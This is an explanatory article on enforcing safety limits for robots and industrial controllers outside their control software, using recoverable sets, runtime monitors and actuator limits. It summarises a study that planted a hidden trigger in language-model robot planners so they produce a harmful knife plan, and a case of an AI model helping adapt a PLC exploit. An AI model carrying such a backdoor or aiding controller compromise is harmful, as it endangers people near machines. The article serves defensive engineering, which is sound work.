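# Enforcing Safety Limits on Robots and Industrial Controllers Outside the Control Software

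## Why safety limits are enforced outside the controller

Computers run many machines that can hurt people. In a factory, refinery or waterworks, a computer reads sensors and sends commands to motors, valves and pumps. Robot arms and driverless vehicles are controlled in much the same way. Engineers can write safety limits, such as a maximum speed or temperature, into the computer's program. They can also put the limits where the program can't change them: in the motor itself, in a switch that cuts the power, or in a separate circuit that checks each outgoing command.

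Many of these machines once had mechanical controls, which had no software to hack. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, digital controls replaced analog mechanical ones in engines and rotating machines because they cost less and performed better. The machines were later connected to networks, which left them much less isolated from the outside world. Putting limits back into hardware costs money and reduces flexibility, so it makes sense only if there is good reason to distrust the control software.

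### The control loop

The plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as a tank, a robot arm or a vehicle. A sensor, a controller and an actuator form a loop around it. The sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in the tank or the angle of a joint. The controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. The actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, turns the command into physical action that changes the plant. The sensor then measures the change, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

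Industrial controllers are very often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run their programs in a fixed cycle. According to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on proving such programs correct, the PLC copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program from top to bottom, writes the results to the actuators, handles network messages and starts again, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. The inputs stay fixed while the program runs (*ESBMC-PLC+*, 2026). This keeps the logic consistent, because every line uses the same readings, but those readings go out of date during the cycle. An arm moving at one metre per second travels one millimetre during a 1-millisecond cycle and ten centimetres during a 100-millisecond one.

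A robot arm's controller runs a similar loop. It reads the angle of each joint, compares the angles with the path it is following, and sends every joint motor a new speed or torque. Robots differ mainly in how much software sits above this loop. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned software, divides a robot into four layers, from the bottom up: sensors and actuators, the operating system and drivers, perception and planning, and the cloud services that train and update the rest. Large learned models increasingly do the planning. All of this software counts as part of the controller, since a mistake or an intrusion at any level can end up as a command to a motor.

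An actuator does not check whether a command is good or bad, so a valve opens on an "open" signal whatever produced it. For this reason, even a small change to a PLC's logic may directly alter the physical process, as *PLC-BinX* (2026) notes in its study of compiled PLC programs.

### Random faults and deliberate opponents

Feng and colleagues describe a traditional division of labour in which safety engineering deals with random faults and accidents, and security deals with people who mean harm. This division is slightly too simple, because safety engineers also guard against design mistakes such as software bugs, which are not random in the way that the failure of a worn-out relay is. But unlike a bug, an attacker can choose the worst moment to act.

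Suppose a fault makes a robot arm swing at full speed at a random moment, and somebody is within reach for 1 per cent of the time the arm is running. About one such fault in a hundred then endangers a person. An attacker who can trigger the same swing at will can wait until somebody is within reach, so nearly every swing they trigger endangers a person.

An attack on the controller can also defeat redundancy. Two shut-off valves that each fail independently once in a thousand demands will fail together once in a million. But if one computer controls both valves, an attacker who takes over that computer can hold both open, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. NIST warns that the extensive redundancy built into the systems that run pipelines and power grids may not be enough against a malicious attack.

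Feng and colleagues observe that an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's perception. The resulting collision is just as harmful when the cause is accidental. A protection that works regardless of the cause would serve both safety and security engineers.

### The compromised controller

An attacker can freely choose the outputs of a compromised controller. Recent cases suggest that it is sensible, though drastic, to assume that even an expensive, well-maintained machine has a compromised controller.

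Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software on its robot arms. If a particular service was switched on, an attacker who could reach it over the network could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in, and so compromise the controller. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and is fixed in version 5.25.1. *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), a notice on the same flaw from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports no known attacks that used it. Neither document covers what an intruder could then have made the arm do, which would depend on any limits enforced below the software.

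PLCs cannot be assumed safe from attack either. At the security company Forescout, a researcher and an AI model adapted a working attack from one model of PLC to another and ran their own code on the second device. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and $535.74 in model fees. The researcher repeatedly had to steer the model out of dead ends, and Forescout accepts that the same person could have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. A later attempt to go further permanently disabled the PLC. One attack on one device is weak evidence about future costs, but it does show that an outsider can compromise a PLC's program. Real intruders have needed less effort than this. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports a series of attacks on internet-exposed PLCs in the US water supply, after which several firms could not view connected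 equipment and some of the equipment shut down.

A learned controller may be unsafe before the machine is first switched on. In *MuTRAP*, a 2025 study from Binghamton University, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in robot planners built on seven different language models. The planners scored at least 99.4 per cent on ordinary requests, but when the attacker's signal was present they produced the harmful plan between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the time. A real UR5e arm from Universal Robots then carried out one such plan with a toy knife and a toy hand. The attacker had access only to the small add-on that fits the central language model to the robot's job, not to the model itself or the robot's hardware.

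People should improve the controller itself, starting by installing the patch, but each patch removes one known flaw. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Binghamton group's own remedy, which is another language model that reviews the robot's plans. Popular Science quotes team member Shiqi Zhang calling it "reasonably accurate". That is useful against careless plans, but less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying until a harmful plan gets through.

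The method in *ESBMC-PLC+* can prove mathematically that a PLC program will follow its stated rules in every future cycle, whatever the sensor readings. But the proof covers only the program that the engineers wrote, not one that an intruder puts in its place. The PLC's built-in watchdog timer may not catch the replacement either. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on PLC security, the watchdog puts the PLC into a fault mode if its cycle runs too long. A malicious program that finishes each cycle on time will not trigger it.

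Enforcement outside the controller assumes that the control program may send any command, and relies on safeguards between the program and the plant. If nobody can predict what a failing computer or a learned model will output, this is the cautious assumption. The design is the same whether a bad command comes from an intruder, a faulty memory chip or a planner that misinterprets a kitchen scene. One can fairly object that this is too pessimistic, since most learned planners are not adversarial. Limits strict enough for the worst possible command will also sometimes block a harmless one.

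### The argument and its six premises

An enforcement layer is any mechanism outside the controller that limits what the controller's commands can do to the plant. Designers would like to be able to claim that, with such a layer in place, no controller output can cause a given harm.

The claim follows if six assumptions hold, which a water tank can illustrate. A PLC runs the pump that fills the tank, and the harm to prevent is an overflow. The enforcement layer is a level switch that cuts the pump's power when the water gets too high. The safety invariant, the condition on the plant's physical state that must hold at every moment, is that the water stays below the rim.

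1. **Every command passes through the enforcement layer.** If the PLC also runs a second pump, on a supply that the switch does not cut, the tank can overflow while the switch works perfectly.
2. **Whoever holds the controller cannot alter the layer.** A switch whose trip level is a number stored in the PLC fails here. A separate safety computer can fail too, if an intruder can get to it; Forescout had earlier worked out a scenario in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge.
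3. **What the layer measures of the plant is accurate within a stated error.** A float that sticks, or a forged reading, leaves the switch waiting for a level that the water passed some time ago.
4. **From every state the layer permits, it can still keep the plant safe.** Water goes on arriving while the pump runs down, so a switch that trips exactly at the rim trips too late.
5. **The layer as built matches its design.** An electrician may have connected the switch to the wrong terminal, or its contacts may have welded shut.
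6. **The invariant really excludes the harm.** Keeping the water below the rim rules out an overflow. It does nothing for a town whose tank has run dry.

The switch must be set low enough to allow for both measurement error and the time it takes to stop the flow. Suppose the rim is at 200 centimetres, the water rises by at most 2 centimetres a second, the flow stops within 5 seconds of the switch tripping, and the switch may read up to 3 centimetres low. When it trips, the true level may be 3 centimetres above the setting, and the water may rise another 10 centimetres before the flow stops. The setting can therefore be no higher than 187 centimetres. At 195, the water could overflow even if the switch tripped promptly every time.

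The general argument is by induction. Let *x* be the state of the plant, *u* the controller's command, and *m* the layer's measurement of the plant. The layer applies a rule *E* and passes on *E*(*u*, *m*) in place of *u*. Let *P* be the set of states that the layer permits. The designer has to show that whenever *x* is in *P*, the next state is also in *P*, for every command *u*, every measurement *m* within the stated error, and every outside disturbance that the design allows for. If the plant starts in *P*, it is then in *P* after every step. If the harm doesn't occur in any state in *P* or on the way from one to the next, it never occurs.

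The argument is appealing because it holds however the controller arrived at *u*. Much of the risk lies in the assumptions behind the notation. When we write *E*(*u*, *m*) for what reaches the actuator, we assume that every command passes through the layer, that nobody has tampered with the layer and that it was built correctly. The proof also requires the plant to start in *P*, so it doesn't cover a tank already filled to 195 centimetres when the switch goes into service.

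The claim is also narrower than it may sound, because a compromised controller can leave the tank empty for a week without breaking any rule in the example. The people who choose the invariant decide whether that counts as harm, and they can choose badly. The Binghamton robot is a hard case for them because its harmful plan called for the same sort of actions as a harmless one, picking up the knife and cutting. Only the object being cut was different. An arm could carry out that plan within any ordinary limit on speed and reach, even with all of the first five premises true.

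A fixed physical limit does not need the premise about measurement. Suppose the tank has an overflow pipe just below the rim that leads somewhere harmless and can carry away more water than the pump can deliver. The pipe measures nothing, so there is no reading for a fault to corrupt or an attacker to forge. The other premises still apply, since somebody may have fitted a bigger pump or let the pipe clog. A motor that physically cannot turn faster than a certain speed has the same advantage. But a fixed limit uses no information about the plant, so it has to suit the most dangerous situation the machine will ever be in. An arm slow enough to be safe beside a person is just as slow when the room is empty.

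## Safety invariants and which of them can be enforced

A safety invariant divides the plant's possible states into allowed and forbidden ones. A state is the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, such as the angle and speed of every joint in an arm, or the temperature and pressure in a reactor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) expresses each limit as a quantity that must never fall below zero. For two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, the quantity is the distance between them minus 30 metres.

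An enforcement layer that only checks whether the present state is allowed will act too late. Suppose the invariant is that an arm never touches a person. An arm that is one centimetre away and closing at one metre per second has not yet broken it. But if its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs ten centimetres to stop, so it will hit the person even if it brakes immediately. Hobbs and colleagues give the similar example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

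### The recoverable set

The layer therefore has to keep the plant inside a smaller set, the recoverable set. These are the states from which the available actions can keep the invariant true forever. A vehicle is not in a recoverable state if it can avoid an obstacle only by turning into a dead end too fast to stop there, because it would then crash.

Several fields arrived at the idea of a recoverable set separately. Control theorists call it the maximal controlled invariant set, mathematicians call it the viability kernel, and people who treat safety as a game against an opponent call it the winning region. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) lists the three as counterparts. A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the plant in the set. The recoverable set is the largest such set that contains only allowed states.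 A designer may use a smaller one, which is often easier to find, but the layer will then step in earlier than necessary.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works out by hand the simplest case, in which a robot drives straight at a wall at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *b*. The robot is recoverable only if its distance from the wall is at least *v*²/(2*b*), so doubling the speed quadruples the distance it needs. A robot backing away from the wall is recoverable at any distance.

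Nobody can work out by hand which states a realistic machine can recover from. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid, which becomes impractical beyond a few state variables. Derajić instead trains neural networks to approximate the boundary of the recoverable set, and one of the methods handles up to 13 variables. An arm with six joints already has 12, an angle and a speed for each joint, and tracking nearby people adds more. Derajić's main construction guarantees that the approximate set never overlaps an obstacle on the robot's map, but not that the robot can recover from every state in the set. An error in the network could therefore still let the robot approach an obstacle too fast.

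### How much room a moving axis needs

The safety limit must allow for reaction time as well as braking distance, because no layer reacts instantly. Suppose one axis of a machine, such as a sliding carriage, moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes act 0.1 seconds after it crosses the layer's limit. This reaction time has to include the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation and the delay in the brake itself.

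If the controller holds the axis at constant speed during the reaction time, the axis travels 0.10 metres before the brakes act and another 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.10 metres while they stop it, so it needs 0.20 metres to stop.

A hostile controller will not hold the axis at a constant speed. Suppose the axis is moving at 1 m/s and the controller accelerates it at 2 m/s² for the 0.1 seconds before the brakes act. The axis travels 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 metres in that time and reaches 1.2 m/s. The brakes then need another 1.2²/10 = 0.144 metres to stop it, for a total of about 0.25 metres. If the designer had allowed only 0.20 metres, the axis would hit the person at about 0.73 m/s.

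In general, with reaction time *t* and hostile acceleration *a*, the distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*).

Even when *v* is zero, an axis can lurch 1.4 centimetres before the brakes stop it. An arm standing still one centimetre from a person is therefore outside the recoverable set while the controller can drive its motor. The designer has to keep the arm further away or cut the motor's power when somebody comes that close.

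The value of *a* must be the most that the motor can physically deliver, whatever limit the controller's own settings contain.

The necessary distance must also allow for people moving. The axis in the example takes 0.34 seconds to stop, and somebody walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 0.34 metres in that time, which raises the necessary distance to about 0.59 metres. Derajić treats such outside influences as an opponent who can react instantly to the robot's actions but cannot foresee them. A guarantee that holds against this opponent also holds against a real pedestrian, who reacts more slowly and means no harm. If the controller is compromised, the layer faces it as a second opponent until the brakes act.

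### What a monitor can enforce

The recoverable set determines where the layer must act. Computer security researchers have studied the related question of which kinds of rules a monitor can enforce on a program it cannot predict.

A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "the tank never overflows." If a run of the program violates the property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "the tank is eventually full again." However badly a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property.

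*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no access to the program's future steps. It must halt a run that violates the rule so far, even if later steps could satisfy the rule, because the program might stop before reaching them. It must also reject any bad run within a finite number of steps, since otherwise it would not halt the program in time. Any rule that meets these two conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt its target enforces only safety properties.

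In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

The converse is false, because halting a program cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that nobody may be denied the use of a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment. But halting the program does not stop the clock, so the deadline still passes.

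Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation traces back to an action that the monitor could have refused. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor cannot prevent the tick.

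A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can let a program continue as though its actions had taken effect, while withholding them until they form a valid sequence, much as a database handles a transaction. For example, the rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit is a liveness property, which a halting monitor can't enforce. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding all actions until the audit occurs.

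Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. Even in software, though, they can't in general enforce the rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens. If a program always opens a new file before closing the last one, the monitor can never safely release the actions it has held back. Holding actions back also fails when they need a response from outside. For example, a monitor can't hold an email until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply until the email is sent.

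### Halting the program does not halt the plant

In Schneider's model, a halted program takes no further steps, so nothing further can go wrong, but a physical plant keeps changing even without commands. A robot arm coasts after its motor loses power, and chemicals in a closed vessel keep reacting.

In the terms that Basin and colleagues use, the layer can refuse a command but can only observe the plant's motion. It therefore can't enforce "the arm never touches a person" as stated, because the touch is not a command it can refuse. The recoverable set allows the rule to be restated in terms of commands. The layer must never pass on a command that could take the plant out of the recoverable set before the layer can act again. By the induction argument in the opening section, a layer that enforces this rule also enforces the original.

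Edit automata can't rely on their main technique in a physical plant, which is to withhold an action until the monitor determines whether to allow it. If the monitor holds back a "close valve" command for two seconds, the tank keeps filling. Ligatti and colleagues accept that their method does not suit actions whose effect depends on when they happen. Sending no command isn't neutral either, because a motor may keep following the last one it received.

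In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), the enforcer can change any of the controller's inputs or outputs but may not block or delay them, so every cycle produces an output. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) allows delays, for rules that combine events with continuous time. Both designs leave the outputs unchanged as long as the controller follows the rules.

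The ability to insert commands is more useful in an industrial plant. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (2020) puts a simplified edit automaton around a PLC in which malware may be forging or dropping commands. If the PLC reaches the end of its cycle without issuing the right command, the monitor issues it instead. Such a monitor can enforce some deadlines that a halting monitor cannot. It can start the refill pump itself within a minute of the tank running low, provided the pump works and there is water to draw on.

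Plants also differ from programs in how rules combine. Schneider points out that several halting monitors used together enforce all of their rules, because any one of them can stop the program. Physical limits may conflict even when each can be enforced alone. Suppose one layer stops a driverless vehicle whenever somebody is in front of it, and another keeps it from standing on a railway crossing. If a pedestrian steps out while the vehicle is on the crossing, no command satisfies both limits. The designer has to compute the recoverable set for all the limits together, which in this case would exclude driving onto the crossing until the far side is clear.

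### Safe states

A layer can't correct a misbehaving controller forever, so most designs aim to finish in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the plant unattended without harm. Safe states also make the mathematics easier, because the designer only has to show that the plant can reach a known safe state within a limited time without breaking the invariant, rather than predict its behaviour for all time. Hobbs and colleagues call a collection of such states a backup set. The fallback controller determines how the plant gets there.

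A parked arm with its brakes on and its power off stays where it is, but whether that is harmless depends on where it stopped and what it was holding. An arm that has pinned somebody against a table will keep pinning them, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load. This is one reason engineers distinguish between stops that cut the power at once and stops that use it to brake first.

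A drone in flight falls if its motors stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that aircraft that can land vertically may come to rest in a safe place, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its safe state is a loiter circle. They also describe a spacecraft that, with its thrusters off, traces a closed ellipse around another spacecraft without coming too close. In their model, the spacecraft can stay on that path indefinitely, but a loiter circle burns fuel, so it is safe only for a while. The invariant for a drone should therefore require enough remaining energy to reach a landing place. Otherwise, a compromised controller can fly in permitted circles until the drone can no longer land safely.

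A surgical robot holding tissue may have no safe state it can reach on its own. If it freezes, the patient's breathing moves the tissue against the instrument. If it opens its jaws, it may release a blood vessel it was holding closed, and if it withdraws, it may tear something. The least harmful option depends on the stage of the operation, which can't be determined from the robot's joint angles. The best a safety layer can do may be to limit the gripping force and hold still until the surgeon takes over. The safety argument then depends on the surgeon, so it must establish how long the patient can wait.

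An exothermic reactor, in which the reaction gives off heat, is dangerous to switch off completely. Suppose that without cooling it initially warms by 3 °C a minute, and that its limit is 30 °C above its present temperature. If a shutdown also stops the cooling pump, the reactor will reach that limit in less than ten minutes, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter. The safe state therefore has the supply of chemicals off and the cooling on, possibly for hours. The safety layer must be able to keep the cooling running even if the controller commands it to stop, and the recoverable set must account for how much cooling water is left.

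An operator may withdraw a robot's permission to act partway through a task, even when nothing is wrong with the machine. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that stopping partway through a physical action can create its own risks, so engineers should define approved exits in advance. For example, a robot carrying a hot casting might need to finish putting it down before stopping. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points during testing and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exit.

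Random testing is a good way to find exits that nobody thought about, but an attacker won't choose the moment at random. If an intruder can forge the withdrawal signal, the exit must be safe from every point in the task. If the robot may keep moving in order to finish safely, a compromised controller can also use that permission to keep it moving, so the layer has to limit which movements count as part of the exit and how long they may take.

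### Harms that no physical limit captures

Everything so far assumes that someone can write the harm as a condition on the plant's state. This is the sixth premise from the opening section, that the invariant excludes the harm. For some harms that premise is false, however good the engineering is.

When a hospital robot hands medicine to patients, the right tablets and the wrong ones may come in boxes of the same size and weight, and the arm makes the same movements with either. In the notation used earlier, the layer applies a rule *E*(*u*, *m*) to the command *u* and the measurement *m*. If *u* and *m* are the same throughout both deliveries, any fixed rule *E* must allow both or block both. To block only the wrong delivery, the layer needs a measurement that differs between the two. The Binghamton robot with its knife poses the same problem if the layer cannot measure what lies under the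 blade.

The layer could add that measurement by reading barcodes on the box and the patient's wristband, and let the gripper open only if they match the prescription. This would probably prevent many mistakes. But the layer would be checking only labels, so it would still allow a mislabelled box, or a correct box for a mistaken prescription. If the layer gets the prescription from the controller, a compromised controller can supply a false one.

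The rule must also cover every way of causing the harm. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every means of sending, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, a robot that cannot open its gripper over the wrong patient's hand may still be able to leave the box on the wrong bedside table.

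A camera and a learned model could judge whether a delivery looks right, much as the Binghamton group's second language model reviews a robot's plans. This lets a layer address more kinds of harm, but it rules out a proof, because nobody can write down exactly which images the model will accept.

Designers can also enforce a stricter rule that is easier to state. Schneider describes this approach for leaks of secret information. A monitor that watches a single run cannot enforce the exact rule, because whether a program's output gives away a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Practical mechanisms therefore enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also forbids some harmless behaviour. In the hospital, a pharmacist could load the robot with one patient's medicine at a time, or the gripper could be wired directly to a button that a nurse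 has to press. A simple device can check the physical conditions in both rules, but the rules take up staff time and move the judgement to a person, who may be tired or in a hurry. The strictest rule, which stops the robot from delivering anything, would be easy to enforce but would make the robot useless.

A physical limit may reduce the severity of a harm that nobody can specify directly. A pump that cannot deliver more than a certain volume per hour limits how much of a drug reaches the patient, whatever the controller commands. But the limit is the same whichever drug is in the bag, and a flow rate that is safe for saline could be fatal with a concentrated painkiller.

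## Physical limits built into actuators

*DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for choosing actuator limits so that no sequence of commands can bring a plant into a dangerous state. Its introductory example is a valve that can feed a tank up to 470 litres of water per second, which lets anyone who controls the valve make the tank overflow. The owner replaces it with a valve that passes at most 330 litres per second. If the tank can't overflow even with the new valve fully open, it no longer matters who controls the valve.

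The smaller valve works only because the tank drains, and drains faster when the water is deeper. Suppose 350 litres per second leave through the outlet when the water is at the rim. With 330 litres per second coming in, the level stops rising below the rim. But if somebody closes the outlet, either valve will eventually overflow the tank.

### Calculating a safe limit

A one-line model shows how to calculate the limit. Let *x* be the height of the water above its normal level, and *u* the change that the actuator makes in one time step:

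*x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

Without input from the actuator, the plant's deviation *x* shrinks by a tenth in each step. Suppose *x* starts at 0 and the actuator can't add or remove more than *U* per step. To raise *x* as far as possible, an attacker adds *U* at every step. The deviation is *U* after one step, 1.9*U* after two and 2.71*U* after three. Each increase is nine tenths of the one before, so *x* stays below *U* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*U*. The same limit applies in the negative direction, so |*x*| stays below 10*U*. If the danger starts at *x* = 8, any *U* up to 0.8 is safe.

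The result depends on the factor 0.9. If the factor were exactly 1, as in a tank without an outlet, the commands would keep adding up. A tighter limit would then only delay an attacker, who would still reach 8 in 800 steps with *U* = 0.01. If the factor were above 1, any deviation would grow by itself. The reachable set of such an unstable plant has no bound, as Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, an earlier paper from the same group.

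Limits of zero would keep a tank safe if it starts at rest at its normal level, but they would not protect an exothermic reactor that overheats when the cooling stops. The reactor is an exception to Giraldo and colleagues' claim that the designer of a plant that starts in a safe state can always find safe limits, because limits of zero would keep it safe.

The position of a robot joint behaves like the case where the factor is 1, because its angle after each step is the old angle plus the distance it has just turned. A speed limit therefore can't keep the joint out of any position within its range, though it does shorten the braking distance and soften a collision.

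### Finding the largest limits

Real plants have several actuators, and each may affect several parts of the state. The general method uses the same kind of equation,

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*),

where *x* and *u* are now lists of numbers, measured from the plant's normal operating point, and the matrices *A* and *B* describe how the state and the commands affect the next state.

The designer first describes the dangerous states as half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all states in which the level in the first tank is at least 8 centimetres above normal. The plant is in danger if its state lies in any of these half-spaces.

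Next, the designer searches for an attack. The equation expresses the state after any number of steps as the sum of the effects of all commands so far. An optimization program can therefore search for commands that stay within the actuators' limits and bring the plant to a chosen dangerous state at a chosen time. The plant is unsafe if the program finds such commands. Even if it finds none, there may still be an attack that takes longer or reaches a different dangerous state.

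To rule out every attack, the designer needs the reachable set, which is too hard to compute exactly. Giraldo and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid instead. They look for a quadratic function *V* of the state that is 0 at the operating point and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface, and a number *a* between 0 and 1, such that

*V*(*t*+1) ≤ *aV*(*t*) + (1 − *a*)*r*(*t*)

whatever the commands. To get *r*, divide each command by its actuator's limit, square the results and take their average. No command can exceed its limit, so *r* is never more than 1. If *V* is at most 1 now, it is therefore at most *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 after the next step, and the state never leaves the ellipsoid. This is the induction argument from the opening section, with the ellipsoid as the set of permitted states. In the one-line model, *V* = (*x*/10*U*)² and *a* = 0.9 satisfy the condition, and the "ellipsoid" is the interval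 from −10*U* to 10*U*.

If the smallest such ellipsoid doesn't touch any dangerous half-space, no attack of any length can succeed. If it does touch one, the result is inconclusive because the ellipsoid also contains states the plant can't reach.

In that case, or if the search has found an attack, the designer uses a program to calculate the ellipsoid and the limits together. The program makes the limits as large as possible by minimizing the sum of 1/γ over the actuators, where γ is the square of an actuator's limit. It must keep the ellipsoid out of every dangerous half-space and each limit no larger than the original one. For a fixed *a* the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best overall, and standard solvers can find it efficiently. The designer repeats the calculation for different values of *a*. The designer does all this before the plant is built or refitted, so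 nothing has to be computed while it runs.

These are the largest limits that this kind of ellipsoid can prove safe, but larger ones might also be safe. How much larger varies from plant to plant. Kafash and colleagues ran 10,000 random trajectories of a plant with two state variables, which nearly filled the ellipsoid. In the same example, one forbidden region reduced the two actuators' limits to 97 and 72 per cent of their original values. Adding a second reduced them to 47 and 28 per cent.

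### Two simulated plants

Giraldo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants. The first has two upper and two lower tanks, each 20 centimetres high. Each of two pumps feeds one lower tank directly and the other through an upper tank that drains into it. The pumps accept 0 to 12 volts and normally run at 8.6 and 3.2 volts to keep the level in both lower tanks at 12 centimetres.

In simulated attacks on the plant with its original pumps, adding a constant offset to the commands and following a plan from the optimizer each made at least one tank overflow. Sending random commands and falsifying the level readings had little effect, so a designer who tested only those two attacks might have thought the plant safe.

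The method then limited the pumps to within 1.48 and 1.65 volts of their normal settings. With these limits, none of the attacks caused an overflow, and the optimizer found no plan that would cause one, even with 5,000 steps. That search required both lower tanks to fill to the rim at the same moment, so it is weak evidence that neither could overflow alone. The ellipsoid, which stays clear of the rim of every tank, is much better evidence.

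The second plant is a platoon of four vehicles driving 2 metres apart at 30 metres per second. An on-board controller in each vehicle maintains the gaps, and wireless signals add acceleration commands to help the vehicles move together. The attacker controls the wireless signals to the first and last vehicles and wants the two in the middle to collide.

With a limit of 4 m/s² on these signals, the attacker can crash the platoon in 2 seconds by braking the first vehicle and accelerating the last as hard as possible. Giraldo and colleagues report that at 2.3 m/s² this simple attack fails however long it lasts, but the optimizer found oscillating commands that still made the middle vehicles crash after 8 seconds. At 1.58 m/s² the ellipsoid no longer overlaps the dangerous states, so according to the method no attack can succeed.

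In the theorem and the tank example, γ is the square of the limit, so γ = 2.19 for the first pump means a limit of 1.48 volts. In the platoon example, γ is the limit itself, so γ = 1.58 means a limit of 1.58.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof for the platoon holds only if the attacker can't touch the on-board controllers, because the matrix *A* includes the corrections they make to keep the gaps. Without those corrections, differences in speed would accumulate in a gap, and no limit above zero would prevent a crash. The proof therefore doesn't cover a fully compromised controller in the sense of the opening section. The limit applies to one signal that the vehicle adds to its own commands and isn't a property of the engine or the brakes, so something on board that the attacker can't reach has to enforce it.

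A physical braking limit chosen only to prevent collisions within the platoon could cause the lead vehicle to hit something in front of it. The example's dangerous states include collisions within the platoon but not with anything ahead of it. If the lead vehicle could brake at only 1.58 m/s², it would need about 285 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, compared with about 113 metres at 4 m/s².

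The linear model underestimates how high the water can rise in the first tank. Outflow through a hole rises with the square root of the depth, but the model uses a straight line that is accurate near 12 centimetres and overestimates the outflow above that level. If both pumps run continuously at their new upper limits, the linear model predicts that the water will settle at about 19.0 centimetres. With the same constants, the square-root law gives 19.9, less than a millimetre below the rim. If both pumps delivered 1 per cent more water than specified, the tank would overflow.

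So the new limits prevent an overflow in the more accurate model, but only barely, and the proof doesn't establish this. Giraldo and colleagues accept that a linear model is valid only near its operating point. They suggest describing a nonlinear plant with several linear models, each for a different operating point, and switching between them.

The guarantee also depends on the starting state. The published proof starts at the operating point, where *V* is 0. The inequality extends it to any other start inside the ellipsoid, but not to every state in which the water is below the rim. If the first tank is at 19 centimetres and the upper tank that drains into it is full, the first tank will overflow within a few seconds even with the pumps within their limits. An operator who fills the tanks higher than usual for a day, perhaps for cleaning, can lose the guarantee without changing any equipment.

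The limits also prevent the operator from switching a pump off. The first pump can run only between 7.12 and 10.08 volts, and the second only between 1.55 and 4.85. If a pipe bursts, somebody has to cut the power by other means. The lower limits are there because the method treats increases and decreases in voltage alike. Sending less water into these tanks never raises any level, so smaller pumps with only the upper limits would protect against overflow just as well. An attacker could then empty the tanks, but the example doesn't count empty tanks as dangerous.

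Tighter limits also slow the plant down when nobody is attacking it. In the earlier paper, Kafash and colleagues used a platoon of three vehicles with gaps of 1 metre, and assumed that an attacker could control all three wireless signals. Their method cut the limits from around 1 m/s² to about 0.2 m/s², and the vehicles took longer to reach the desired speed. At 0.2 m/s², one signal acting alone would need about 14 seconds to change a vehicle's speed by 10 kilometres per hour, instead of about 3. Giraldo and colleagues say the slower response was not an issue in their own two examples, but accept that some plants can't tolerate it.

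### Limits that act only near danger

Giraldo and colleagues suggest adaptive limits. A plant could use its full range normally and switch to the safe range when it detects an attack, or the limits could tighten as the plant gets closer to danger. *Control Barrier Function-Based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) combines the two approaches. It detects attacks using a condition on how the state approaches the edge of the safe region, and adapts the recovery to how close the state is to that edge. According to its abstract, the detector misses no attacks.

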